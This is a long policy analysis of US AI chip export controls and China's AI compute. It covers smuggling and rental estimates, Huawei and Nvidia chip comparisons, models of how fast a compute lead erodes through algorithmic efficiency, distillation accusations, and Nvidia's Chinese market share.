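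Miller cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be idle, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. Many of these chips are in medium-sized data centres that state-owned companies run poorly and that can't serve large models reliably. Miller raises the possibility that the controls contributed to the waste by convincing officials that AI chips mattered, which encouraged state companies to buy chips they couldn't use, but he considers the evidence for this weak. The shortage and the waste can both be real, because idle chips in a badly run provincial data centre are of little help to DeepSeek.

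### The DeepSeek leak and Meituan's redesigned model

In July 2026 Liang answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript spread online. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that the leak had frustrated Liang. This report makes it likely that the transcript records a real meeting, but doesn't confirm any of its numbers. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) compare the transcript's main technical claims with public specifications and their own engineering estimates.

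Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That comparison is fair on peak 8-bit speed, since 16,000 Ascend 950s provide about 8,000 H100 equivalents and 4,000 B300s provide about 10,000. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also find it reasonable for inference, where they estimate that one Nvidia chip does the work of three to five Ascends. For training, they estimate eight to ten Ascends, because Huawei's chips are slower at arithmetic and large clusters lose time to failures and communication.

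The ratio for inference may overstate the performance of the chips DeepSeek had at the time. The closest comparison uses the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei was not due to ship until late 2026. Any chips that had arrived by July were more likely 950PRs or older 910Cs, which have slower memory.

Some reports implied that DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said only that it had optimised V4 for them, and Huawei said only that its systems would support the model. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. Training includes pre-training, the very large first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words, and post-training, in which developers refine it. Much of post-training has the model produce and grade answers, which resembles inference and suits Ascends better. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that 16,000 Ascends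 could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training. They found no evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends is consistent with that.

The delivery company Meituan did complete a large training run on Chinese chips. Its LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. It also disclosed that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. This suggests the chips were Huawei's older 910B or something similar.

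Meituan designed the model around its hardware. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the training compute was roughly

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

The 6 is a standard approximation for the number of operations that training needs per parameter per token. Using every parameter for each token would have taken 33 times as many operations. Meituan's engineers also divided the work among the chips in six ways to make up for each chip's weakness. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run took about 33 days, though Meituan hasn't published its duration or how efficiently the cluster ran. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

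A chip shortage therefore needn't prevent a large training run, but it slows the work, and the delay grows with every experiment. By the same estimates, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run the size of Kimi K3's, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory finish in five. The final run may be only a fifth or less of a project's total compute, and a lab that can wait seven weeks for that run can't wait as long for each of the tests before it.

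Huawei has designed around scarce memory too, which is why the 950PR does without the high-bandwidth kind.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based these figures on separate estimates of how many chips left legal supply chains and how many chips dealers sold in China.

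On the supply side, the researchers listed every case from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had been diverted or gone missing. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100e, to a company that passed them on. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China.
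- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100e.

Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But investigators have also surely missed many shipments. Epoch AI's median guess is that a quarter of the trade has come to light. As a simplified version of the calculation, suppose half of the alleged chips arrived:

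(282,000 × 0.5) ÷ 0.25 = 564,000 H100e

This is close to the 530,000 that Epoch AI gets by simulating thousands of combinations of assumptions, but it depends heavily on the detection rate. A rate of 10 per cent would give 1.4 million, and a rate of 80 per cent would give 176,000. The assumed rate of a quarter comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

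On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters had found dozens of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. In a middling case, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This method gives about 700,000 H100e over the two years.

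| Source | Period | Chips | H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

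Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips but 47 per cent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The estimates are also not fully independent, since ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's dealer model follows CNAS's.

Customs records provide a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) examines the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, that amount would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have innocent explanations. For instance, if a server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The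 180,000 shouldn't be added to Epoch AI's estimate, which probably includes many of the same chips.

Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and it catches some smugglers. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers declared as electrical components. That shipment was worth about 0.4 per cent of the gap in the trade data.

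Newer allegations would raise the total. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, from November 2026, reports a claim that 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, reached China through deals involving a former Megaspeed executive. That would be about 240,000 H100e, more than twice what Epoch AI counted as missing from Megaspeed. The claim is unproven and doesn't match the earlier reporting well, since Epoch AI thought most of the missing chips were Blackwells. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced shipments in six months of government records and counted only chips the documents named. It considers its findings almost certainly too low.

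### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies have gotten more compute by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them. ChinaTalk puts the rented total at about a million H100 equivalents. Renting was generally legal until November 2026. Customers can sign contracts through a subsidiary and use the chips remotely. The largest known customer is ByteDance.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025). Their company had earlier rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware. When Singapore tightened its checks, the data centre asked the company to register a business in Malaysia instead. This arrangement was slower and more complicated than training in China, but it gave the engineers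 access to chips they couldn't import.

The November 2026 rule is meant to end large rentals of this kind. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. A site that supplies a leading lab would easily exceed the rule's threshold.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster says an owner may need a licence to put them to a new use, such as serving a Chinese customer, even if the owner had no part in the original export. Putting an American chip inside a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement. But American officials can't easily switch off a data centre in Johor. Under the rule, a data centre that keeps serving large Chinese customers without a licence after mid-February 2027 may "face future export restrictions", a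 penalty that matters only if its operator wants more chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that Washington may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

A Chinese company could still stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred H100s at each of many unconnected sites, because the rule only adds together sites that work as one system. Chips scattered this way are of little use for training a large model, but they can run copies of a finished one. Even a well-enforced rule would therefore restrict training more than inference.

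The rule is interim and a later administration could withdraw it, but Congress could make the restriction more durable. The Remote Access Security Act, one of several bills that American Action Forum lists, would bring remote use of chips directly under export law. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are.

The rule began to affect Malaysia before it was published. Banking executives told the *Straits Times* that about half of the financing deals for new data centres there had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 13 November 2026). Their estimate covers future projects, so it doesn't show that any Chinese customer has already lost capacity.

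### A commanding lead, or a lesson in economy?

Miller concluded in July 2025 that the controls had given the United States a "commanding lead" in AI hardware, but he thought they had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. In December he told the Senate that America still had a substantial lead in computing power, while China led in electricity (Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Feith (2026) went further in testimony the following June, arguing that China's best chips were falling further behind, in large part because of the controls.

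Miller's case has mostly held up, though one of his figures was much too low. He cited the commerce secretary's statement that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Huawei relied heavily on TSMC dies and foreign memory for those chips, so the higher figure reflects gaps in the controls more than the capacity of Chinese factories.

Others think the main effect was to teach Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum, said in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese labs had found ways to make attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times simpler to compute. He said they did this because they had less compute, "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique". American agencies offer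 a different explanation for Chinese progress, accusing six labs of training on American models' outputs.

*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in *American Affairs*, makes a similar argument about factories. It holds that Chinese chipmakers would have avoided inferior domestic machines if they had been free to choose, and that the controls "added rocket fuel" to the domestic toolmakers. It expects new Chinese factories to be able to use domestic machines for half of their equipment by 2028. Its conclusion that the American strategy has failed is premature, since it also reports low and inconsistent yields at SMIC and expects most Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026 to be of older types.

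The national gap might matter less than Miller suggests because, according to CSIS, China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up. CSIS thinks China could already match a 100,000-chip American cluster and might later reach 300,000 to 500,000 chips. The largest known site in China, at about 130,000 H100e, has only just passed the first of these sizes. The campus most likely to give a Chinese lab a cluster of the size CSIS described may be in Malaysia, where the November rule now applies.

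The evidence that controls reduced the amount of compute in China is fairly strong. It is plausible that they also made Chinese labs more efficient, but this is harder to test because any company with less money than Google has reason to economise. If a shortage of chips caused the efficiency gains, the most efficient methods should come first from the labs with the fewest chips. If ByteDance, which rents a large number of chips, is just as inventive as DeepSeek, competition on price would be a better explanation.

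The November rule could provide another test of whether a lack of compute is holding Chinese labs back. If it is, labs that lose rented chips in 2027 should release weaker or later models than rivals that never depended on them. If labs can make up for the loss by economising, there should be little difference. Licences and smuggling would blur the result, but the premium on smuggled chips would help to interpret it. A rising premium would mean that labs still badly needed Nvidia's chips, while a falling premium would mean that Huawei's chips or better methods had begun to replace them.

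Beijing subsidises Chinese toolmakers both for machines that America restricts and for those it doesn't, so comparing the two categories can help separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies. Faster gains by Chinese suppliers in restricted machines would suggest that the controls are helping them, while equal gains in both would probably be due to the subsidies.

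## How fast an advantage in computing power loses its value

By the end of 2026 the top five American labs should have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese labs, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. This is possible because the compute needed to reach any given capability keeps falling. For example, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021.

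Cheaper chips explain part of that fall, and the rest comes from better algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability developers get from each unit of compute. It rises when they find better data, model designs or training methods. A competitor that learns the same methods can match an older model with far fewer chips.

### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and trains a new model today. Each year, better methods divide the compute needed to match that model by g, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of h. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when (g × h)^t equals R, so

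t = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

With R = 10 and g = 6, if export controls froze the follower's compute (h = 1), the lag would be 2.30 ÷ 1.79 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. Epoch AI finds that worldwide sales of AI compute have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the follower's compute grew that fast (h = 2.5), the lag would be 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

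The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so extra chips add little to it. In the second case, a leader that doubled its advantage from tenfold to twentyfold would lengthen the lag by only about three months.

The value of 6 for g comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on one capability scale. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, which is hard because newer models usually have both. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models share data and training methods and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute buys. In

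capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The three generations gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

That estimate is very uncertain. The second Llama generation alone gives a g of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues got 9, with a range of 3 to 40, when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. The table shows how the lag changes for R = 10.

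| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Lag if the follower's compute is frozen | Lag if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 14 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 9 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 20 | 9 months | 7 months |

### Comparing the formula with the measured lags

The formula gives the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, so the fairest test is how long Chinese labs took to pass each American record. Ten American models set records in Epoch AI's dated capability scores between September 2024 and February 2026. Chinese labs took four to nine and a half months to pass each one, and six and a half on average. DeepSeek's R1, for example, passed OpenAI's o1-mini after just over four months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5 after eight.

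Chinese labs caught up at least three months sooner than the formula predicts with R = 10 and g = 6, probably because R was smaller during those years. The value of 10 is a projection for the end of 2026. At the end of 2025, the five American labs had 6 to 7 million H100 equivalents, and all Chinese users together had about 2.8 million. If the top five Chinese labs had half of the Chinese total, R was between 4 and 5, and the formula gives a lag of about seven months with h = 2.5. If this explanation is right, the lag should grow by about three months as R rises to 10.

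Efficiency may also have risen faster than sixfold a year. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came eight and a half months after GPT-5 and almost matched it with about a seventh of the training compute, which implies a g of around 15. This estimate relies on only one pair of models and a speculative compute figure for GPT-5. V4 Pro's developers may also have benefited from American models' outputs, in which case better algorithms would explain only part of the gain.

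Most published lags look backward, measuring the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. For these lags, h must be the growth of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, which gives a lag of eight months for R = 10 and g = 6. That is at the top of the six-to-eight-month range for general ability. When the leader's compute is growing faster than the follower's, a backward-looking lag is shorter than the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so it understates how far behind the follower is.

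### How methods reach competitors

The formula assumes that the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. In practice, methods and capabilities spread through several channels.

Publication is the most open of these, but what labs publish may account for only part of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, far less than sixfold. With g = 1.9 and h = 2.5, a tenfold gap would take about 18 months to close.

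The experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of the compute used for V4 Pro, and Patel and Han think some of the most important inventions matter mainly because they make very large runs possible. The experiment also covers only pretraining, not post-training. Still, it suggests that a follower relying only on public pretraining recipes would be much further behind than Chinese labs are.

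Chinese labs learn a good deal from one another. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, notes that Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation that attention requires. Many Chinese companies publish technical reports along with their models. American labs have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

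The labs evidently think small disclosures can help competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the company hesitated to publish a record of how well its models predict text because it shows rivals where OpenAI stands. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

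Open-weight models spread capability more directly, since a developer can download one and improve it without paying for pretraining. When Meta's Llama models were among the best available, Chinese developers could build on the results of American spending. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so they mainly help weaker labs catch up with Moonshot or DeepSeek and do little to help those two catch up with Anthropic.

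Employees take methods with them when they change jobs. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way efficiency gains spread as labs stopped publishing. A researcher who knows which of a hundred ideas worked can save a new employer the compute needed to test the other ninety-nine. The effect on the gap between countries is hard to measure, because moves between two American labs spread methods without helping China.

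### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the training needed to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American AI models since 2024. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies said the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and obtained "capabilities worth billions". They also said the practice let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it had put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

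Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already reported such campaigns, which Chan says ran through networks of accounts that hid who ran them. The three companies compete with the labs they accuse, but their separate reports make it likely that large-scale distillation took place. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese labs have also published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

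Distillation also can't start until the follower has access to the stronger model. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff and selected organisations for more than three months in 2026, so outsiders had no legitimate way to collect its answers during that period. If American labs withhold their best models for longer, Chinese labs that depend on distillation should fall further behind, while those that rely on their own methods should be less affected.

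### Why better algorithms don't eliminate the lead

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs have two effects. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each developer get better results from the same spending. A small lab eventually matches a large lab's earlier performance, but by then the large lab has used the same improvements to go further.

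By Ho and colleagues' figures, tenfold more compute gives a larger lab a lead of 0.39 points (0.168 × 2.30) over a smaller one on their scale, about the difference between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, better methods add about 0.3 points a year to both labs' models. The smaller lab therefore reaches the larger one's old level in a little over 15 months, but it is still 0.39 points behind because the larger lab has improved by the same amount. In practice, large labs also increase their spending faster, so the gap can widen.

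The value of a constant lead depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which software had mastered by the early 2000s. Some everyday programming may be approaching such a ceiling. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. A small lead is worth far more in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, where the side with the better model may win everything.

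A government that threatens to withhold a particular capability therefore has leverage for perhaps a year. It has lasting leverage only over customers that always need the best model, and only while its companies keep advancing.

### What the labs' own data add

The labs have recently released data that help show where their gains come from. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On their logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

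Capability rose quickly before 2026 even though pretraining barely improved. GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the same data, GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

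Chinese labs adopted this kind of training quickly. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that when pretraining quality is held constant, open-weight reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models do overall (with a range of 35 to 75 per cent), so about half of the progress doesn't require a better pretrained model. If American labs now get more of their gains from pretraining, Chinese labs may find it harder to keep up, because they are most reluctant to use Huawei chips for pretraining.

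The jump in 2026 may be a one-time recovery. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement, which used only a small set of text.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They used at most about ten times as much computing as Meituan used to train LongCat on Chinese chips.

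Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Outsiders who make this mistake attribute to compute some gains that came from better methods. If estimates for other labs are also too high, and the error has grown over time, the true g is above 6. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it to test new methods. An advantage in compute may therefore matter more for the number of experiments a lab can do before the final training run than for the size of that run.

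### New chips matter more than old ones

Most of the world's AI compute is very new because chips improve and sales grow quickly. If the stock doubles every nine months, half of it is less than nine months old and about 60 per cent is less than a year old.

The nine-month figure from Epoch AI is for the computing power sold each quarter. The total stock grows at the same rate if sales keep growing steadily, and in 2025 it grew even faster, tripling. Older chips soon add little compared with new sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped enough of them to equal about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is more than all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

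Control over new supply therefore works quickly, even though a government can't take back the chips a country already has. Suppose China can use 14 per cent of the world's compute and then gets no new chips at all, while the world total grows 2.5-fold a year. Its share falls to just under 6 per cent after one year and about 2 per cent after two. In the formula, R also rises by a factor of 2.5 each year, so every year of a complete ban adds

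ln 2.5 ÷ ln 6 = 0.51 years

or about six months, to the lag. No actual ban is this complete, because China makes some chips itself and obtains others through smuggling and rental.

Lifting the ban would reverse the effect almost as fast. If China's share had fallen to 6 per cent and it then received 20 per cent of new supply, its share would recover to about 14 per cent within a year and 18 per cent within two. The difference between a country's share of the stock and its share of new supply shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each year. A few years of strict controls therefore leave little lasting advantage in hardware if a later government relaxes them, unless the leader used the time to build something the follower can't buy.

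Both effects depend on rapid growth, which may not continue. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and already takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. If the stock of chips doubled only every three years, about a fifth of it would be less than a year old. Cutting off new chips would then take much longer to have an effect, and a country that already had a large stock would be harder to pressure.

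### Could AI-run research make the lead grow?

The formula assumes that g, the rate of improvement, is the same for everyone. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models could themselves do research on chips and algorithms. A lab with more compute could then run more automated researchers and more experiments, and the better models that resulted would speed up its research further. That lab would improve faster than its rivals, and its lead could grow instead of fading.

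If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, two years of improvement arrive in one, and g rises from 6 to 36. If the leader then keeps every improvement secret and the follower continues at 6, the leader's effective advantage grows sixfold a year. Even with h = 2.5 for both, the follower falls about eight months further behind each year.

The outcome is very different if the methods leak. If each improvement reaches the follower after a delay of d years, the formula becomes

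t = (ln R + d × ln g) ÷ (ln g + ln h)

| Delay before methods spread | Lag at today's pace (g = 6) | Lag at double the pace (g = 36) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 6 months |
| Six months | 14 months | 11 months |
| One year | 18 months | 16 months |

With R = 10 and h = 2.5, the lag is stable in every case in the table and shorter when research is faster. As g rises, the lag depends less on the compute gap and more on how long the leader can keep its methods secret. But each month of lag then represents more progress. At the faster pace, an 11-month lag is as large a difference in capability as an 18-month lag today, and a difference that large could be decisive in a cyberattack or a war.

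Some methods also work better at larger scale, so even a method that leaks may help a large lab more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the improvement grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a lab with ten times the compute would get about 30 per cent more benefit, which adds only about a month to the lag. The paper is about whether such methods weaken the case for runaway AI-led progress, and Davidson thinks they do so only slightly.

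Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. Work on training data may be especially easy to automate, since a system can try different datasets and measure which gives the best model. Patel and Han found that better data produced the larger part of the public gains in pretraining efficiency.

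The recent acceleration has other possible explanations, though. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, compares the progress of individual labs. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI-run research had caused a second acceleration, one would expect a lab that had already adopted reasoning training to speed up again. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later. METR had access to much more of Anthropic's internal evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

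The American lead, measured by how long Chinese labs take to catch up, has not grown so far. Chinese models took an average of 197 days to catch up with the first five of the ten American records, and the same average for the last five. But the last of those records dates from February 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining was only beginning to accelerate. If AI-run research is starting to turn compute into a growing lead, Chinese labs should take clearly longer to pass the American models of late 2026. A widening compute gap alone could add about three months, so only a larger or continuing increase would be good evidence of a self-reinforcing lead.

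## Whether limits on chip sales give the market to foreign rivals

A common economic objection to chip controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Jensen Huang argued this for years as Nvidia's chief executive. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, also argues that American leadership comes from selling to the whole world and that every restriction gives buyers a reason to leave, though it acknowledges that Huang's view suits Nvidia's interests.

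The argument has four steps:

1. Nvidia loses its Chinese sales and has less money for research.
2. Chinese chipmakers take over those customers and improve by serving them. This is called backfill.
3. Chinese developers stop writing software for Nvidia's chips.
4. Huawei, now larger and with better software, competes with Nvidia in the rest of the world.

Each step could happen without the next. Huawei could win most of the Chinese market and still have nothing to export.

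### Nvidia's research money

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. Before the controls, China's share was 20 to 25 per cent. At that share, and with Nvidia's other sales unchanged, China would have bought $26 billion to $35 billion of chips. By this estimate, Nvidia is losing at least $24 billion a quarter in sales.

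NVIDIA's research doesn't seem to have suffered. The company reported that its quarterly operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, rose 57 per cent in a year to $9.2 billion. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times as much.

The $24 billion is also too high, because selling to ByteDance would have reduced Nvidia's other sales. TSMC can't make enough chips for everyone, so most of ByteDance's chips would have come out of other customers' orders. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. That forecast assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's supply commitments also rose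 from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests it is more worried about getting enough chips than about finding buyers.

Nvidia can therefore sell its whole output elsewhere for now, except for chips designed for China. When Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, because few buyers elsewhere wanted a deliberately weakened chip. In a slump, Nvidia would also be unable to replace lost Chinese orders with sales elsewhere.

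Nvidia's direct sales to China may understate what it earns from Chinese demand. In the quarter to July 2025, it billed $10.2 billion, or 22 per cent of its revenue, to customers in Singapore (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*). Nvidia said that more than 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre revenue billed there came from orders by American-based customers. It has since stopped reporting Singapore separately, and in November 2026 the US government confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips. Whatever the investigation finds, Nvidia still earned money from the chips that smugglers took to China and from those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, so the controls have cost it less than the fall in direct sales implies.

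### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He did not define the market. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises more exact figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Together, these figures imply a market of about 2.01 million data-centre AI chips. In the table, the unit figures below Huawei's are calculated from the shares.

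| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | About 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | About 380,000 | 19% |

Chinese chipmakers are clearly winning customers. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 per cent from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips. Huawei's shipments, which had been just over 300,000, rose by at most 270,000, about half of Nvidia's loss. Most of the smaller Chinese suppliers also grew.

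Market shares counted in chips tend to understate how much of China's compute comes from Nvidia. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, while the average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times that speed, and Nvidia's software gets more out of each chip. IDC's count of shipments in China also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips are largely Nvidia's, and at the end of 2025 they were equivalent to about a million H100s.

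How far the 34 per cent understates Nvidia's share depends on which Nvidia chips IDC counted. They had twice the arithmetic speed of Huawei's chips if they were all as fast as the H200, but less than a third of Huawei's speed if they were all as slow as the H20, which does have good memory bandwidth. IDC can't have counted any licensed H200s, because the first ones reached China in August.

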